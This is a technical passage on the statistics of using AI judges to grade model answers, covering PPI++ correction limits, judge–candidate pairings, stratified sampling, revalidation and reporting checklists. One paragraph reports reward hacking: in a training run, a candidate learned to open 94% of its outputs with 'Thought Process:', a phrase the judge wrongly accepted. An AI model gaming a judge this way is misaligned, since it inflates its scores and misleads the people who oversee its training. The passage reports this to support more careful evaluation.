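The number of labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels for one candidate. Even with unlimited verdicts, PPI++ makes each label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better with right-or-wrong verdicts and randomly chosen labels, unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the question. For the judge in the running example,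 ρ² is 0.58, so 400 labels could be worth about 960 without a judge.

They then proved that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the labels at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. For example, suppose a candidate answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 90 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. ρ² is then 0.39, and 610 labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 1,000 without it.

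Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and MT-Bench with models from 2024. The saving in human labels stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the saving slightly.

The limit rises if the judge is better at grading than the candidate is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the candidate could reduce the labels needed by a factor of up to four. In mathematics, this is most likely when the judge matches final answers to a reference, which even small judges do well. The limit is more restrictive for new frontier models on problems without a reference, where human labels are also most expensive.

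Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested the correction formula on newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, giving 56 pairings. The formula needed fewer labels than direct human checking in only six pairings, even without counting what it takes to get the verdicts and find wrong answers to label. The largest saving, a factor of 1.45, came from GPT-5.5 judging Llama 3.1 8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but correcting its verdicts took four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. PPI++ might have saved labels in more pairings, but they did not test it.

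They also tried a method that needs no judge, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampling from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.6 points because it used too many labels on small groups.

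### When to revalidate and what to report

If the judge model, prompt, reasoning budget or extraction program changes, the evaluator should test the new procedure on the existing labelled set. A new candidate, subject or difficulty level requires new labels. If 200 labels had established a TNR of 80%, labelling 50 of a new candidate's wrong answers would reveal a fall to 60% about four times in five, but would usually miss a fall to 75%.

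Checks must be more frequent when the judge provides the reward in training, because the candidate keeps changing and can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the candidate's outputs became "Thought Process:", the kind of opening phrase that the judge wrongly accepted. Outside training, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that rankings lose precision if evaluators collect too little new human feedback, even when a judge supplies many more verdicts.

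Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting judged scores, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) provides another for describing and reviewing experiments with judges. A report on mathematical grading should include at least:

- the judge's exact version, prompt, settings and extraction rules, and the share of unreadable verdicts
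- who labelled the answers, how the evaluators sampled them, and how often the labellers disagreed
- the number of correct and wrong answers in the untouched part of the labelled set
- the TPR and TNR for each candidate, with intervals
- the raw and corrected pass rates, the correction method, and what uncertainty the interval covers.

For the running example, the result could read: "The judge accepted 60.0% of 1,000 answers. On 200 correct and 200 wrong answers from the same candidate, the judge's TPR was 95% (±3.0 points) and its TNR was 80% (±5.5). The corrected pass rate is 53.3% (±5.7)." If another candidate's corrected rate were 56% with a similar margin, the report should not rank the two.
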